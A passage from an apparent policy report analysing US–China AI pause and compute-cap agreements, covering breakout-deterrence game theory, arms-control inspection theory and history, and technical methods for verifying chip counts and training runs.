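| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

The choice between pausing and advancing is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race if there is no monitoring.

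The danger to a pause is a *breakout*, a secret or sudden violation meant to win a lead before the other side can respond. The *response window* is the time a state has to detect a breakout and respond before it succeeds. If the victim finds out in time, it resumes development and both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0, but if it finds out too late, the cheater gets 3.2.

Monitoring must remove the advantage of cheating, and it must burden each country less than the pause benefits it. If inspectors would uncover a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month, they catch it within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). A successful breakout is worth 2.2 more than a race, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race. Cheating therefore offers no advantage once *m* is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or 0.383/*w*.

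Gan also assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Since a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month, which is an average of one every 18 months. Both tests can be met only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89, months.

Just enough monitoring to deter cheating by making it unprofitable would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. Holding a cheater's chance of success to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, even with a twelve-month window, which is more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

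The longer the pause lasts, the faster the lagging state could catch up by breaking out of it. At the start it is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that stood still, because about 81% of its early progress comes from copying the leader, and copying slows as the gap closes. Compute doubles every six months in both countries, so a later breakout uses more chips and reaches the leader's frozen position sooner. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which monitoring can still deter cheating but costs more than the pause is worth.

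The date when support ends depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. Support ends at month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart its programme or compute doubles every three months instead of every six. A clause committing both sides to the same safety research would extend support to month 25.5.

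Gan does not model a capacity cap, but the window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. A cap that stopped the lagging state's compute from growing would therefore also stop the window from shrinking. This gives a leader willing to pause development a reason to want a capacity cap as well, provided that the cap preserves its lead.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar test, comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. It concludes that verified agreements would probably be more stable. They may be easier to abandon suddenly, but the other side can abandon them just as quickly once it detects the violation, so the defector has little time to build a lead.

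### What happens as the two sides draw level

Gan's results give the leader another reason to resist parity. If the lagging state has as much compute as the leader but remains six months behind in capability, its catch-up time at the start of the pause is 4.4 months instead of 12.0, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That catch-up time is below the 6.89 months needed for the agreement to begin at the assumed cost, although the agreement could begin at half that cost. Gan's equal-compute case leaves out copying, which would let the lagging state catch up even faster.

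If the two countries are equal in capability as well, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not enough to win. Support for the agreement lasts until month 12.4 if winning requires a twelve-month lead, but the agreement never starts if six months is enough.

China is probably closer to the leader than the lagging state in Gan's main example. That state's own research is only as productive as 1.7% of the leader's compute would make it, and it relies on copying for the rest. For a rival that doesn't copy, Gan provides a formula that works for any ratio of compute. With a lag of six months, it gives the following catch-up times:

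| Leader's compute relative to the rival's | Catch-up time at the start | Support lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen to one | 12.5 months | month 13 |
| Eight to one | 10.4 months | month 9 |
| Five to one | 8.7 months | month 5 |
| Equal | 4.4 months | never starts |

The first three ratios come from counting only recorded Chinese chips, then adding smuggled chips, then rented ones. The calculation assumes that both countries devote the same share of their compute to research, and Gan's scenario begins only when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. The dates are therefore not forecasts, but they show that leaving chips out of a treaty's count could shorten the time the treaty would hold by more than half.

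More compute helps the leader by lengthening the response window, but a stronger position also makes its rival harder to deter. If the leader would win 55% of control in a contested race instead of 50%, the lagging state's payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.32 under a joint pause and from 1.0 to 0.88 in a race. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2, so cheating becomes more tempting. Support for the pause then ends at month 10.8, or at month 2.9 if the leader's share is 60%. Gan doesn't connect the leader's compute to its share of control, so the model cannot show which effect would be larger in practice.

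These numbers are assumptions, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The cost of monitoring covers only resources and leaves out the transparency–security trade-off, the risk that inspections expose secrets. This omission matters most for the lagging state, because that risk is its main objection. Racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so two suspicious governments might race even when an agreement could work.

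The definition of a successful breakout is also questionable. Gan considers the leader to have lost its position once the lagging state overtakes the frozen frontier. But in the same scenario, a leader that restarts only after the full 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if the cheater can use a temporary lead, perhaps to attack or to extract concessions.

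A higher risk of catastrophe does not always make the agreement easier to sustain. Gan also ran the game with an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the much higher figure from the scenario behind the model. At that risk, the leader would at first rather let a cheater go ahead than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not believable. Safety research gradually makes a restart less dangerous, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement loses support almost immediately.

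Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would rather pause as long as it trusts the other to pause too. They therefore reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. With Gan's payoffs, their conclusion holds if a one-sided advance has more than a 34% chance of causing catastrophe, rather than the assumed 20%. Above that threshold, a breakout is worth less than cooperation even if the other state doesn't respond, and monitoring is useful mainly as reassurance. Much of the disagreement between the two accounts is therefore about how likely a one-sided advance is to cause catastrophe.

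### How decisive the race is

How much a state loses by giving up its lead also depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage raises the chance of winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each chooses how much effort to put into safety, which reduces the risk of disaster but slows its progress. When the model's decisiveness parameter is 1, a state that is half a unit ahead wins about 62% of the time, and when it is 10, that state wins more than 99% of the time. Moving to parity, where each state wins half the time, would therefore lower the leader's chance of winning by about 12 percentage points in the first race and 49 in the second.

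Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states sacrifice safety for a small edge. They also found that when states learn each other's capabilities, those that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety sharply to win. Openness about capabilities lowers the overall risk unless the race is highly decisive. In a winner-takes-all race, a treaty could therefore encourage the recklessness it was meant to prevent if it brought the two sides level and let each confirm that they were.

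*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the study found a wider gap between the leader and its rival lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. So whether preserving the leader's advantage makes the world safer depends partly on how much each side fears the other's victory.

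Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the leader a different role from the usual one. Their two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe. When the race is winner-takes-all and the technology is fairly predictable, their formulas give these results:

- Between equal rivals, a joint pause is stable if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.
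- If the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides make the same choice, it is content to pause beside a pausing rival however mild the catastrophe. The lagging state agrees only if catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.
- If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, these thresholds fall to 0.8 for equal rivals and 2.2 for the lagging state.

In this model, the lagging state resists a pause because it would be left with only a 12% chance of winning. The leader willingly accepts a pause that protects its advantage. This fits the idea that leading states object to parity more than to restraint. The model has no cheating and only one round of decisions, so it can't be used to study enforcement. Parity makes a deal more attractive to the lagging state, but in Gan's results it also leaves both sides less time to respond to a violation.

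A leader may slow down even without a treaty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress becomes dangerous when it runs ahead of safety research. If the risk is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leading firm stops and waits, even though its rival keeps racing and may catch up. When the firms are level, both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever if the effective risk exceeds a threshold. That threshold is 5% a year if joint progress at full speed raises profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half that speed.

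Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The comparison is uncertain, because a firm that loses the lead still earns money, while a state may fear losing its independence. Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related outcome in which each firm wants to stop only if the other does. When neither can monitor the other reliably, both keep going, hoping the other will give up first.

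### When a leader would accept a cap

Gan's payoff formulas can also be used to compare types of cap. Suppose the leader expects to win 80% of control in a race and thinks a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, half the figure in Gan's main example. Racing is then worth 2.56 to the leader. An agreement that gives each side half of control is worth 2.5, so the leader slightly prefers to race. A freeze that preserves its 80% share is worth 3.58, so the leader would strongly prefer it to racing. These figures exclude the cost of monitoring, which would make both agreements somewhat less attractive.

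The same leader would accept parity if it expected a higher risk of catastrophe or a smaller share of control. At a catastrophe risk of 40%, racing is worth only 1.72. If the risk stays at 20% but the leader expects a share of 60% instead of 80%, racing is worth 1.92. The break-even share at 20% risk is about 78%. American models lead Chinese ones by only months, a much smaller lead than in chips, so an American government could reasonably expect a smaller share of control than the chip count suggests.

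Under a freeze, the lagging state has little to lose by cheating, which is a serious drawback for the leader. With 20% of control, the lagging state gets 1.42 from the agreement, 0.64 from a race and 3.2 from a successful breakout. At Gan's monitoring cost, deterring cheating would require a response window of about 41 months, but the main example begins with twelve. Twelve months would be enough only if monitoring cost about a quarter as much. The leader could make cheating less tempting by offering the lagging state a larger share, but it would then keep less of the advantage that made the freeze attractive.

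A leader that expects its rival to catch up can use a freeze to preserve an advantage it would otherwise lose. A leader whose advantage is growing can expect better terms if it waits, unless it thinks a catastrophe or an attack by its rival may come first. The US lead in chips was growing in late 2026, which gave the United States a reason to delay even a cap that would preserve that lead.

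## Arms control theory on why the lagging state resists inspection

A cap on computing power would require China to give up less than the United States, but China would have to prove that it was complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why the need for proof can be enough to prevent a deal. Arming is wasteful, as war is, so rivals should prefer to agree on limits. They rarely do, and fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why, because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse this access because of the **transparency–security trade-off**, meaning that inspectors who check compliance also learn things that would help an enemy.

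### When no level of inspection works

Their model has an inspected state that might arm and an inspecting state that wants to prevent that. In each round, the inspecting state either proposes how to divide whatever the two states dispute or takes a costly step, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up. The inspected state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and can then try to arm in secret. If the inspecting state catches it, the deal ends.

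A deal has to meet a *transparency requirement*, which means that inspectors must catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable. In symbols, this is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

where τ is the chance of catching an attempt in any one round, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that round, and *k* is its cost. *W* is what the inspected state could expect once it had the new weapons, *V* is what it would get if punished, and *S* is what the two states save by having a deal. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts the next round. The left side is what a cheater stands to lose and the right side is what it stands to gain.

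The deal must also meet a *security requirement*, which is that inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and attack or outbuild the other. The inspected state can break the deal too, by expelling the inspectors and then arming. If the combined value of these two options exceeds the total benefits the deal has to divide, no division will satisfy both states.

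Suppose, with invented figures, that a conflict would give the inspecting state 50% of everything at stake and the inspected state 40%, and destroy the rest. New weapons would raise the inspected state's share to 80%. Each attempt to build them costs 1% of the stakes and succeeds one time in five, and both states value the next round at 90% of the present one. Spies catch 20% of attempts without any inspections. Whatever the inspecting state gains from exposure, the inspected state loses. Coe and Vaynman's formulas then give these results:

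| Inspecting state's gain in a conflict for each extra 10 points of detection | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest detection rate that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.5% of the stakes | 67% | 82% | Yes |
| 1% of the stakes | 75% | 51% | No |

If inspections exposed nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But the inspecting state can't credibly promise not to use what it learns. This is another commitment problem, in which the inspected state can't trust the inspecting state's promise. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

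Gan modelled a pause in AI development without counting the harm a country suffers from exposure to inspectors. That harm could also shorten the pause. If admitting inspectors took away a fifth of what a country gains by pausing instead of racing, whether or not it later cheated, support for the pause would end after about a year instead of at month 18.9. If the loss were above about 43% of that gain, the pause would never start.

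### Britain and Iraq

Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they would have exposed its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a situation acceptable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if France learned of the shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise to help against a German attack.

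The model assumes that both states already know each other's strength, and that the danger of inspections is that they make an attack or a build-up more effective. Britain's case goes beyond this because Britain also had a bluff about its strength to protect. Inspectors may therefore harm a lagging state both by showing an enemy where to strike and by revealing to everyone that the state is weaker than it seemed.

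Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after it suspended its banned weapons programmes. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so to protect Saddam Hussein. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed access to both. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman selected only a few cases, so their evidence is better at showing that the trade-off can block a deal than at showing how often it does.

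### Where data centres fall

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They rate each technology on two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical differences, on how much the two uses share development and deployment, and on how fast one can be turned into the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they see more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

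| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with a mix of monitoring methods | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites: a "dead zone" with no agreements |

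Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. They judge that 23 strongly support their theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral. Only five cases are in the dead zone. Of these, biological weapons are the one case with an agreement, which has no system for verifying compliance. They record no attempt to negotiate limits on motor vehicles, so that case is little help in explaining why talks fail.

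They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because any sign of military use would be hidden in the software. But they excluded components such as microprocessors from their cases, so they did not rate data centres. Integration would be high, since one cluster may serve commercial products, research, intelligence analysis and the armed forces. Distinguishability depends on the rule. A capacity cap covers every chip, so inspectors don't have to tell military from civilian use. In this respect a cap resembles the naval limits of the 1920s, although satellites cannot count chips inside a building the way spies could count battleships under construction.

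A training threshold is closer to the dead zone. The chips used to train a forbidden model can be identical to those used to answer users' questions, and a software change is enough to switch them between the two tasks.

A technology's position on these scales can change. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles. A proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. If AI developers ran their largest training runs in buildings used only for that purpose, inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets.

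### What inspectors would learn

Inspectors at a data centre would learn much more than whether a state was keeping to the rules. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists supply bottlenecks, outages and the sites that do national-security work among the things monitoring might reveal. In China, inspections could also expose smuggled chips. The table shows how a rival could use each kind of information, and whether inspectors would get it by counting chips for a cap or by reading usage records for a threshold.

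| What inspectors would learn | How a rival could use it | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Total number and type of chips | To judge how long the state needs to catch up and how hard to press it in a crisis | Count |
| Failure rates and outages | To estimate how many of the chips actually work | Records of use |
| Bottlenecks in memory, networks or power | To aim export controls or sabotage at the scarcest part | Both |
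| Military and intelligence workloads | To direct spying and cyberattacks at the right sites | Records of use |
| Exact locations and power supplies | To choose targets in a war | Count |
| Foreign chips obtained against US law | To trace the sellers and close the supply route | Count |

Losing a site of a given size would hurt the weaker state more, because the site would be a larger share of its compute. The Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 3% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. A site of the same size would be about 0.6% of the compute held by the five largest American owners.

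If inspectors recorded the serial numbers of smuggled chips, American investigators could trace the chips back to the first buyer, and perhaps to the dealers in between. China would then lose future supplies, in addition to revealing the smuggled chips it already had. The United States could promise not to use the information, but a later administration could break that promise, and the rules against smuggling would still be in force.

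China also has a reason for caution unrelated to being behind. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are riskier for a closed state, because less about it is already public and its government or armed forces are more likely to run the inspected sites. American data centres mostly belong to companies that publish accounts and announce new sites. Some Chinese resistance might therefore continue even if China caught up.

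### Whether a refusal gives the weakness away

Refusing inspection may itself reveal a state's weakness. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can prove how good their products are but cannot lie about it. The seller with the best product will offer proof. Buyers then know that every silent seller has something worse, so the next best seller offers proof too, and this process, called *unravelling*, continues until only the worst stays silent. If it applied to chips, China would gain nothing by keeping inspectors out, because Washington would conclude that China had the fewest chips it could plausibly have.

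The argument holds only if disclosure itself does China no harm. Suppose China's total is equally likely to be anywhere between ChinaTalk's low and high figures, 1.8 and 4.8 million H100-equivalents, and China wants Washington to believe the total is high. If admitting inspectors does as much harm as appearing to have 0.6 million fewer, China will admit them only if it has more than 3 million. Washington can then infer from a refusal that the total is between 1.8 and 3 million, or 2.4 million on average. If the harm is equivalent to 1.5 million or more, China will refuse regardless of its total, and Washington learns nothing about the total from the refusal.

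Unravelling also requires every state to want to look strong. China may prefer to look strong when it bargains and weak when Washington is considering tighter export controls. Coe and Vaynman cite research by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a strong state may hide its strength to keep its rival from preparing countermeasures. A rival also learns less from a refusal by a state that is habitually secretive, as China has been about its nuclear arsenal. Even if Washington guessed the total correctly, it would not learn which sites do military work or who supplies the smuggled chips.

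But ambiguity can also harm the state that maintains it. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the misunderstanding contributed to the invasion of 2003. An American government that thought China was hiding a large stock of chips might likewise speed up its own programme. A lagging state has the most reason to refuse inspection when exposure would seriously harm it and its rival is unlikely to assume the worst.

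Published estimates have already weakened China's case for hiding its total computing power. China is well behind the United States even at the top of ChinaTalk's range, so on this point an inspection would reveal only the size of the gap. American intelligence agencies may already have a narrower range.

The estimates reveal much less about supply routes, reliability and military work than about the total, so China's objection to inspection is stronger on those subjects. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, for example, has a wide range and rests partly on guesses, whereas an inspector's list would identify particular chips in particular buildings.

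### The leading state's secrets

American companies would have to admit inspectors too, and they have more worth stealing. A finished model's weights are stored in files, so a thief who copies them gets the result of the training run without paying for it. Inspections that leaked training methods could also speed up the copying that the lagging state relies on in Gan's model, and give the leader less time to respond to a breakout.

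The United States has withdrawn its own inspection proposal to protect its secrets. In the early 1980s it proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, giving inspectors access to almost any missile-related site. The Soviet Union refused. American officials later concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The Reagan administration raised a similar concern about talks on anti-satellite weapons, telling Congress in 1984 that disclosure through inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

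The United States would object more to a training threshold than to a cap on computing capacity. Inspectors could check a cap by counting chips, which reveals nothing about models, but to check a threshold they would have to rerun jobs, which requires access to the code, the data and some version of the weights. China would be exposed under either rule.

### Better monitoring and better spying

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) warns that better technology does not always ease these objections, and Daley applies the point to AI. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare any large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would be meant to prevent surprise and would not cap capability.

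Daley draws three warnings from earlier arms control. Access that proves compliance also exposes secrets, better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors, and governments decide politically how much proof is enough. He argues that these problems reinforce one another. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the deal use this uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. AI makes this worse because it can draw conclusions from data that look harmless. A series of simple compliance reports, combined with satellite images and hiring records, might reveal how often a company runs experiments. A rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better tools.

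In the invented example above, inspections that catch between 67% and 82% of attempts are acceptable to both sides. If the inspecting state's gain from exposure doubles, no detection rate is acceptable to both. Better monitoring from outside has the opposite effect. If spies and satellites could catch 62% of attempts instead of 20%, the two states would not need inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman think improved satellites explain why the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded after the missile freeze proposed in 1964 had failed. Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to the fact that missiles and space rockets had come to look more different. Satellites are still a poor substitute for inspectors in the case of AI, so any agreement would probably depend on cooperative inspection, and Daley's warning about what compliance data would reveal would apply. He has not measured how much the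 data would reveal, and the technical remedies he discusses are meant to reduce it.

### How much verification is enough

Even with better monitoring instruments, a government must decide how much undetected cheating it should accept. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, distinguishes monitoring, which gathers information, from verification, which is a political judgment about whether the other side is complying.

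Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, shows that American views of how much verification is enough have varied widely. Early in the Cold War, opponents of any limits on American forces demanded "foolproof" verification. In the 1960s, supporters of modest arms control settled for "adequate" verification, which would deter militarily significant cheating or detect it in time to prevent harm. The Reagan administration then asked for "effective" verification, a much stricter standard, because its officials thought that even minor cheating could help the Soviet Union. Each standard followed from beliefs about Soviet intentions and the uses of nuclear weapons, and those beliefs could not be tested with instruments.

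Demands for more inspection can also be meant to prevent a deal. Some of Reagan's officials asked for on-site inspections because they were confident Moscow would refuse. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that players who did not want significant arms control made the real difficulties of verification worse. Daley cites the example of muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheater and insisted that any remaining chance of successful cheating ruled out a treaty.

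Coe and Vaynman give politics a smaller role. They argue that domestic opponents are an obstacle only because the severe trade-off leads each state to refuse the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers some support for both accounts. American negotiators limited what inspections would expose by proposing intrusive ones at only one production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. But Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous, because they decided that their military was resisting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

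For a training threshold, the two governments would have to decide how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, and how reliably and quickly they must find it. These choices could determine whether any deal is possible. In the middle row of the invented example, inspections that catch 67% of attempts are enough to deter cheating, and both states can accept them. A government that insisted on catching 95% would be demanding more access than the other could safely give.

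## Technical studies of proving compliance without exposing the rest

Inspectors could check a limit on computing power today by visiting data centres and counting chips, but they would also see much else. Engineers are developing methods that reveal less, but most are still prototypes or designs on paper. Scher and Thiergart conclude that physical access can often make up for missing technology, which helps a government that can tolerate inspectors. China has more reason to keep them out, so an agreement acceptable to Beijing probably depends on the methods still being developed.

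Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and checking that monitored chips are used within the rules. The table compares the main methods in light of the two countries' current chip holdings.

| Method | What it can show | What it may reveal | Side more exposed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip registers | What a state admits to owning | Totals, sites and suppliers | China | Ready, but someone must check them |
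| Satellite images | Large data centres | Little that a rival can't already collect | Neither | In use |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Locations and capacity of sites | China | Utilities must share their data |
| On-site counts | Number and type of chips at a site | Location, layout and origin of the chips | China | Ready |
| Power meters beside the chips | A rough ceiling on undeclared work | How busy a site is | China | Laboratory measurements |
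| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups can't efficiently train a large model together | Number and layout of the chips | China | Tested prototype |
| Records of use, with sealed re-runs | That the declared work is what ran | Models and code, if the seal fails | United States | Parts tested, full system on paper |
| Secure enclaves in existing chips | That agreed code ran | The result, and which chip produced it | China | Small tests |
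| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | That a chip followed agreed rules | Much more than agreed, if there is a backdoor | Whichever side trusts the maker less | Design on paper |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a particular run obeyed a rule | Only that fact | Neither | Too costly for large models |

### Finding undeclared chips

An agreement would begin with each state declaring its chips and data centres. The other side could then check the declaration, which proves nothing by itself. Any large group of undeclared chips would be a violation, whatever they were used for.

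Analysts can use satellite images to check a declaration without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this method reliably identifies data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s draw, because such sites need cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size. A site with 1,000 H100s uses chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. The estimate rests on a single study, in which image-classification software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They would not rule out a state hiding a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents if it actively tried to conceal it.

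Satellites could support a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP much better than one at 10²⁴, unless several hidden sites worked together. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the lower limit in little more than a day but would need over three years to reach the higher one.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A site with 100 H100s uses no more electricity than many ordinary businesses.

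Sales records can narrow the search for hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. China would probably have more untraced chips to account for than the United States, since buyers of smuggled chips avoid leaving records.

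### Counting chips and tracking new ones

Counting chips on site is the most developed method, and inspectors need not stay inside after the count. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Guards at a data centre could likewise check what goes in and out. The initial count would still reveal the site's size, and it could show that some of its chips had arrived illegally.

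New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and that governments could halt production at any factory that refused to cooperate.

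Much of this monitoring would take place in Taiwan for Nvidia's chips, but monitors of Huawei's chips would have to enter Chinese factories, where they could learn how many chips fail testing and how much memory is available. Washington could use both facts to design export controls. A register of new chips would therefore expose more of China's industrial weakness than America's, even if the same rules applied to both countries.

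Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay would show roughly how far the chip was from each server. According to Scher and Thiergart, this might reveal only a general location, and inspectors would not need physical access to the chips. But it requires new chips or an additional processor beside each existing one. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the answers. The key would also identify the chip, which is a problem for owners of smuggled chips.

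### Measuring what the chips do

A training threshold also requires evidence of what the chips have run, which inspectors can get by re-running some of the declared jobs. Until recently, a small mismatch in the results could have come from rounding, which varies with the order in which chips add long lists of numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that modern software for running models gives bit-for-bit identical results if the checker knows certain settings. An operator who reports those settings can no longer blame rounding for a mismatch. The finding covers running models and may not apply to training.

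Re-running jobs could expose the operator's code and models. Scher and Thiergart propose doing it in a data centre that both sides trust to keep the code and models secret, though they call this "a tall order".

A meter on the electricity supply would reveal much less. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies, so one reading can fit many different workloads. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements of Nvidia A100s, an older chip, to calculate how much hidden work a trusted meter could rule out. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind. It fell to about 6% under the tightest restrictions, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work. A meter can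 therefore usefully supplement re-running but can't replace it.

Even 6% of a large site's compute is a lot. At a site with 100,000 H100s, it equals the peak output of 5,900 of them. Those chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day, but would need more than two and a half years to reach 10²⁷. The method, like satellites, is therefore less useful for enforcing lower thresholds.

Slowing the links between groups of chips makes large training runs impractical. This would protect American trade secrets better than re-running jobs, because inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a working version on real hardware, which its developers tested with compliant, non-compliant and adversarial operators in "somewhat-representative conditions". Better techniques for training over slow links could undermine the method.

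### How a state could prove that a run stayed under the limit

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to check records without handing them over. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify the device that would collect the evidence. The proposal relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes its hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Applied to a training threshold, the procedure would go roughly like this:

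1. Monitors fit devices called network taps to the cables that carry data in and out of a data centre. The taps send hashes of the traffic to the other government, while the operator keeps the data itself.
2. The operator declares which jobs it ran and how much compute each one used.
3. The other government picks some of the hashes at random and asks the operator to account for them.
4. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed computer with no outside connection. The computer checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the work and compares the amount of compute with the limit.
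5. The computer issues a message in an agreed form, such as "pass" or "fail".

The operator can't substitute a more innocent-looking record at step 4, because the other government already has the hash of the real one. The other government also doesn't have to check every record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

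The number of checks doesn't depend on the number of records, which affects the two countries differently. If American data centres produced eight times as many records as Chinese ones and each side made 3,200 checks, any given Chinese record would be eight times as likely to be checked as an American one. China would rely on the sealed computer for a larger share of its activity, although American companies would probably lose more if the seal failed.

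Both sides can watch the taps, which are passive splitters in the optical fibre. The taps let the operator see every hash that leaves and confirm that nothing else goes with it, so neither government has to trust a chip that the other made. The taps record only what crosses the boundary of the data centre, so they would not directly stop someone from training a secret model inside, though they should make it hard to get the model out unnoticed. Guards would also have to make sure that no other connection existed. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

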